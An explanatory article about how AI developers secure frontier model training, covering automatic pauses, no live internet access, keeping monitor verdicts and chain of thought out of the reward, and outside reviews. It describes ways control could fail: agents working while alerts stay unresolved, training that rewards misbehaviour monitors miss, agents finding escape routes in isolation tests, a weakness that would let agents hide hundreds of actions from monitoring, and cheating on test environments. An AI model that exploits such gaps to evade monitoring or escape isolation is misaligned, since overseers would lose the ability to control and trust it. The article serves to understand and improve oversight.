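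The proposal gives more people the power to stop a run. 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another staff member would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, and that each senior reviewer could veto the run. If someone discovered a new weakness that undermined the case, all related runs would be paused under a prepared plan.

A training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, which covers periods when the supervisor is asleep or away. But a supervisor can acknowledge an alert in a second and may then need an hour to understand it. The agent could keep working during that hour unless the rule also pauses the run until someone resolves the alert.

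The guidelines also cover what to do when prevention has failed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend storing transcripts so that nobody, including the agent, can alter them. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Otherwise they could delete the model and still train its successors on its output. Mowshowitz is unsure whether the measures would be enough, but thinks they would be a large improvement if OpenAI implemented them fully.

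OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company should train frontier models with no live internet access. This is OpenAI's strongest later measure, and it doesn't require a monitor to judge anything. Like a shield that removes an action from the learner's choices, it rules out every call to the live internet, harmless or not. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training than after release, because at that stage it is less certain how the model will behave.

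Before resuming training in October, OpenAI tested the isolation of its training systems by having agents try to break out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it has since installed patches and tightened its network restrictions.

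### Keeping a monitor's verdict out of the reward

If a monitor's verdict counts towards the reward, training favours any behaviour that improves the verdict, including misbehaviour that the monitor fails to detect. Developers may therefore leave the verdict out of the reward to keep the monitor as an independent check.

This matters most for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, because monitors often find the clearest evidence of bad intentions there. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend not showing it to automated graders. Following this rule has proved difficult. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and OpenAI made a similar mistake. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports no clear loss in how well monitors could read the affected models' reasoning,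 but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Blocking is harder to separate from the reward, because an attempt that ends early usually earns nothing. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but does not explain how. A developer could leave blocked attempts out of the training update, which would remove the direct penalty for being blocked. But attempts the classifier missed would still earn their scores, so some of the incentive to evade the classifier would remain.

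Developers do include some judgements in the reward. OpenAI also recommends that graders penalise attempts to exploit a test environment, because otherwise training would reward successful cheating. It makes sense to use some detectors in the reward and keep others only for checking the result.

The independent check may weaken even if nobody trains against it. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December. The company has therefore proposed that developers should have to meet criteria focused on how well they can monitor their models before they pass a first capability limit. It did not say how anyone would enforce such limits.

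### What outsiders have checked

Most of what is known about these monitors comes from the companies that built them. SecurityBrief reports, for example, that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Employees can report only what they notice, so this result doesn't show how many problems both they and the monitor missed. In five months, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no alerts at the highest level.

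OpenAI also claimed in October that its test agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The claim does not rule out a route that was harder to exploit.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in 2026. Their findings, published on 22 October, included several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This serious gap would defeat both alerts and automatic pauses, which work only on monitored actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
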